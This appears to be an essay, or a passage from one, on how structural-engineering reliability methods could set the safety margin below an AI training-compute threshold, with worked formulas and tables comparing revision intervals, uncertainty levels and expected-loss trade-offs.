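If a regulator lowers a limit each year by the expected efficiency gain, the limit will be too high whenever the gain is larger than expected. Structural engineers decide how much extra margin to leave by estimating how uncertain each quantity is, choosing how often they are willing to be wrong, and calculating a multiplier from both. For a compute threshold revised once a year, this method gives a margin of about 79 times if the regulator knows the danger point, and about 750 times if the danger point is uncertain by a factor of ten.

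### Separate factors for load and strength

The European structural code, published in Britain as BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), recommends multiplying a building's permanent load by 1.35 and its variable load, such as people or snow, by 1.5. If a floor carries 10 tonnes of permanent load and up to 4 tonnes of people, the engineer designs for

10 × 1.35 + 4 × 1.5 = 19.5 tonnes

The engineer also divides the strength by a factor for the material. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists 1.3 for timber and 1.0 for structural steel. Each separate factor is called a partial factor, and the values differ because some quantities are better known than others. In the same paper, the weight of concrete varies by about 5% around its average, while the heaviest load that occupants impose in 50 years varies by 26%.

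Engineers can choose the factors to reach a target probability of failure, usually expressed as a reliability index, β. This is the number of standard deviations between the average outcome and failure. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the probability of failure is

P = Φ(−β)

where Φ is the same function as in the aircraft calculation. For homes and offices, the European code's target is a β of at least 3.8 over 50 years, or about one failure in 14,000. It is 4.3 for buildings such as concert halls and 3.3 for farm buildings that people rarely enter.

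In 1981 Galambos, in *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, explained a simple way to calculate the index for steel structures:

β = ln(R / Q) / √(V_R² + V_Q²)

R and Q are the average strength and load, and V_R and V_Q are their standard deviations as fractions of those averages. In Galambos's example, a beam designed under an older rule was on average 2.6 times as strong as its load required. With V_R at 0.13 and V_Q at 0.11, its β was 5.6. A lighter beam that met the new rule was on average 1.8 times as strong as required, and its β was 3.5. His rough guide is that each extra unit of β makes failure about ten times less likely.

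The calculation needs data on how much loads vary, how much the material varies and how well the theory predicts strength. Galambos used 41 tests on beams of the same general type to assess the theory's predictions, but he says the final values still involved some judgement.

The targets come largely from experience. Galambos and his colleagues calculated β for existing American designs, found it was typically about 3.0 for gravity loads, and adopted that as the target. Most of the European factors also come from long building tradition. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history of the American work, says that setting factors by judgement works well while a technology is stable or changes slowly. AI regulators have no comparable record of thresholds that worked for decades.

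A code can also miss its target by a wide margin in individual cases. Köhler and colleagues checked 810 design situations and found an average β of 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, but the values ranged from 2.4 (one failure in 120) to 4.5 (one in 290,000). One cause is that the code uses a factor of 1.5 for every variable load. When they allowed a separate factor for each type of load, the best values were 1.60 for occupants, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow, and the spread in β fell by almost half.

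### The parts of a compute margin

Galambos's index uses the logarithm of a ratio, so it suits a compute margin, which is also a ratio. As before, the regulator sets the limit at the estimated danger point divided by k. The limit fails if the true danger point drops below it before the next revision. In powers of ten, the multiplier has to be

log₁₀(k) = μ × t + β × √((σ_g × t)² + σ_c² + σ_d²)

where

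- t is the time in years from the estimate to the next revision
- μ is the expected efficiency gain per year, in powers of ten
- σ_g is the uncertainty about that gain
- σ_c is the error in counting FLOP
- σ_d is the uncertainty about the danger point.

The three uncertainties are standard deviations, also in powers of ten. To cover 95% of cases, β is 1.645.

Epoch AI's best guess for the efficiency gain is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A tenfold gain is one power of ten, so μ = 1. The ends of the interval are both 0.70 powers of ten from the middle, and on a bell curve 80% of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations, so

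σ_g = 0.70 / 1.28 ≈ 0.55

If the regulator knows the danger point and counts FLOP perfectly, a limit revised yearly needs

log₁₀(k) = 1 + 1.645 × 0.545 = 1.90, so k ≈ 79

The yearly margin of 79 is about 1.9 powers of ten. A limit revised every three months needs a quarter of that exponent, or 0.47, so k ≈ 3. The yearly margin is consistent with the Epoch AI interval it came from. It runs out within the year only if efficiency rises more than 79-fold. The interval leaves a 10% chance of a gain above 50-fold, so a 5% chance of one above 79-fold is plausible.

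But nobody knows the danger point. Suppose σ_d is 1, which means a roughly two-in-three chance that the true value is within a factor of ten of the estimate, in either direction. Then

log₁₀(k) = 1 + 1.645 × √(0.545² + 1²) = 2.87, so k ≈ 750

The regulator can split this margin into partial factors, as in a structural code. The expected gain accounts for a factor of 10, uncertainty about the gain for 2.7, and uncertainty about the danger point for 27.8. Their product is about 750. If the regulator had covered 95% of cases for each uncertainty separately, the factors would have been 10, 7.9 and 44, with a product of about 3,500. That is more than necessary, because the two estimates are unlikely to both be badly wrong in the same direction. The European code makes a similar allowance by setting the load at 0.7β from its average and the strength at 0.8β, instead of both at the full β.

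Errors in counting compute have little effect on the margin. European guidelines allow an error of 30%, or 0.11 powers of ten, and including it as a standard deviation raises the multiplier from 750 to about 765. If every developer understated its compute by the full 30%, the errors would no longer partly cancel, and the regulator would have to multiply the whole margin by 1.3, which would still only raise it to about 970.

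Epoch AI's tenfold rate already includes post-training, so a cautious regulator who also applied Heim and Koessler's tenfold buffer for future post-training, reaching 7,500, would count it twice. The buffer makes sense only with a rate for pretraining alone. Epoch AI also collected separate estimates of a threefold yearly gain for pretraining and another threefold gain for post-training. These multiply to 9, which is close to 10, though the post-training figure is an informal estimate that Anthropic published without its reasoning.

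Some post-training does belong in σ_d. If testers fail to draw out everything a model can already do, they will set the danger point too high. This baseline error exists even if methods never improve again.

### Revising more often or knowing more

The regulator can shrink the margin by revising the limit more often or by estimating the danger point better. The table gives the multiplier needed to cover 95% of cases, leaving out counting errors.

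| Time between revisions | Danger point known | Uncertain by a factor of about 3 | Uncertain by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6,200 | 9,400 | 27,000 |
| 1 year | 79 | 165 | 750 |
| 6 months | 9 | 27 | 160 |
| 3 months | 3 | 13 | 81 |

Revising the limit quarterly instead of yearly reduces the margin from 750 to 81. Revising it more often than that would help less, because even a limit revised daily would need a margin of 44 to cover the uncertainty about the danger point. Only better evidence about danger can reduce that part of the margin. With yearly revision, narrowing σ_d from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the margin from 750 to 165.

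Such evidence might resemble Zhang and colleagues' estimates of the scores attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, but for tests of dangerous abilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development worldwide, also recommends using capability tests to recalibrate compute thresholds. It still defines the threshold itself in terms of compute, on the grounds that tests can't cover every risk.

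Frequent revision helps less if the estimate is old when it takes effect. If officials take six months to turn an estimate into a rule and then revise it yearly, t is 1.5 years and the margin must be about 4,200 instead of 750. With quarterly revision and the same delay, it must be about 340 instead of 81. A regulator who can publish a new figure within weeks may therefore gain more than one who revises every quarter using old data. Developers also need to know which limit applies to a training run that lasts several months. If the limit in force on the first day applies throughout, t grows by the length of the run.

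Lowering the limit doesn't recall a model whose parameters anyone can download. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends margins large enough to last between calibrations, especially for this kind of model. Users can still improve a released model through better post-training, though not through better pretraining. If post-training gains were threefold a year, users could improve the model by the equivalent of 27 times more training compute within three years.

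### How far to trust the numbers

The figures for σ_g and σ_d are judgements, unlike data on beam strength, which engineers can improve by breaking more beams. The value of 1 for σ_d is only an illustration. If it were 2, the margin for yearly revision would be about 26,000.

The margin also depends on the estimate of the efficiency gain. MIRI's forecast of a 20-fold gain, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, raises the yearly margin from 750 to about 2,400. The range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if read as an 80% interval, lowers it to about 160. With quarterly revision, the three estimates give 100, 81 and 60. The choice of estimate therefore matters much less if the regulator revises the limit often.

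The quarterly figures, however, depend on progress being steady. The calculation treats the yearly gain as unknown but constant, so each quarter brings one-fourth of it, measured in powers of ten. Reasoning training was worth roughly a tenfold increase in compute on some tests, and a gain that large within one quarter would far exceed a margin of 3. Even if the danger point were known, a regulator would be unwise to rely on a margin that small.

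The shape of the probability curve matters too. The table repeats the yearly calculation for a known danger point with two curves that fit Epoch AI's interval equally well. One is the bell curve, and the other is Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which gives more weight to extreme values.

| Share of cases covered | Multiplier with a bell curve | Multiplier with the other curve |
|---|---|---|
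| 95% | 79 | 101 |
| 99% | 190 | 870 |
| 99.9% | 480 | 230,000 |

The choice of curve makes little difference at 95%, but at 99.9% it changes the multiplier by a factor of almost 500, and no data on AI progress could show which curve is right. Structural engineers have the same difficulty, so they agree on standard curves. *Reliability*, part of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) model code, says engineers should calculate failure probabilities with standardised types of distribution. This makes designs comparable, but BSI's code says the resulting probabilities are "notional" and don't necessarily match how often structures fail.

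Copying the target for buildings would therefore be a mistake. With β at 3.8 and σ_d at 1, a limit revised yearly would need a margin of a factor of about 210,000. If the estimated danger point were 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in two weeks. The extra protection would also depend entirely on the part of the curve that nobody can check.

The formula also can't correct a baseline set on the wrong quantity. It covers errors in estimating how much training compute makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes instead from compute used while a model is answering, or from many copies working together, no multiplier on training compute reliably covers it, just as the aircraft safety factor of 1.5 didn't cover the rudder reversals on Flight 587.

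The safety factors in the European structural code don't cover human errors like these. For buildings where failure would be worst, the code suggests increasing the load factors by only 10%, and says other measures are normally preferable, such as having a different organisation check the design. For an AI threshold, that would mean asking outsiders to look for dangers that the regulator's estimate has left out, which is probably worth more than raising the multiplier from 750 to 825.

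### The cost of too large a margin

A larger margin puts more harmless models over the limit. Suppose the estimated danger point is 10^27 FLOP. With yearly revision and a margin of 750, the limit is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Quarterly revision gives the same protection with a margin of 81, which raises the limit to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. As of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP but only about 30 above 10^25. Quarterly revision would therefore have kept tens of models under the limit, nearly all of them far below the estimated danger point.

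The burden grows over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the regulator lowers the limit tenfold a year to keep up with efficiency, the gap between the limit and the frontier widens 50-fold a year. After two years, a limit that started at a hundredth of the largest training run would be at 1/250,000 of the largest run at that time.

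Fixing a probability of failure leaves these costs out. *Reliability Requirements*, a text on structural design, describes a fixed requirement as a simplified way of making a decision that a full analysis would base on risk. The fuller approach is to choose the limit with the lowest expected loss. Let c be the cost per year of lowering the limit by one power of ten, and H the expected harm if the danger point falls below the limit. The regulator then minimises

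c × log₁₀(k) + H × P

where P is the probability that the limit fails. This version assumes that each power of ten costs the same, which is rough, because very low limits would reach university laboratories and hobbyists. For yearly revision and a danger point uncertain by a factor of ten, it gives:

| Harm H as a multiple of c | Best multiplier | Chance the limit fails within the year |
|---|---|---|
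| 10 | 640 | 6% |
| 100 | 11,000 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 79,000 | 0.03% |

The 95% rule and its multiplier of 750 are therefore right only if H is about 11 times c. A regulator who adopts the rule accepts that ratio, perhaps without noticing. The ratio is probably much higher for a threshold that triggers only notification and testing, where c is small, than for a ban. A ban's best margin is therefore smaller, unless the harm is enormous. But the larger multipliers still depend on the far end of the probability curve, even when they are chosen by minimising expected loss.

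*Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software that flags suspicious financial transactions. The best threshold depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed crimes, how common the crimes are, and how the risk scores are distributed. All of these can change, so the paper measures the extra loss from leaving an old threshold in place. Investigators can eventually learn which transactions were criminal, whereas an AI regulator may never learn whether a forbidden model would have done harm.

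For AI misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds should be based on expected harm. It proposes a minimum threshold for hacking but finds less data for biological weapons, where experts' estimates of how much a model would help at each stage are still missing. Without those estimates, a regulator can't calculate H with any confidence. A fixed probability is easier to apply and check, and it can still roughly reflect the costs if the regulator chooses a stricter probability for reporting duties than for bans.

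Some industries use a rule between the two. As Koessler and colleagues describe it, regulators set one level of risk that is never acceptable and a lower level that needs no further action. Between those levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In British nuclear regulation, for example, the two levels for a member of the public are a one-in-10,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of death per plant-year. The rule favours safety when costs and benefits are close, but critics call it vague.

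Structural engineers' advice could support either a lower reliability target for AI or a decision not to build a model at all. JCSS's *Target Reliability* recommends a lower target when a load or strength varies by more than 40%, because high reliability would then be prohibitively expensive. On the bell-curve assumption, the yearly efficiency gain alone varies by almost 200%. But JCSS also asks engineers to add the direct cost of failure to the cost of construction and divide the total by the cost of construction. If this ratio is above 10 and the damage is large in absolute terms, it recommends a full analysis of costs and benefits, which may show that the structure should not be built. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and California's law counts $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe. If a model trained at that cost caused that much damage, the ratio would be about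 72.
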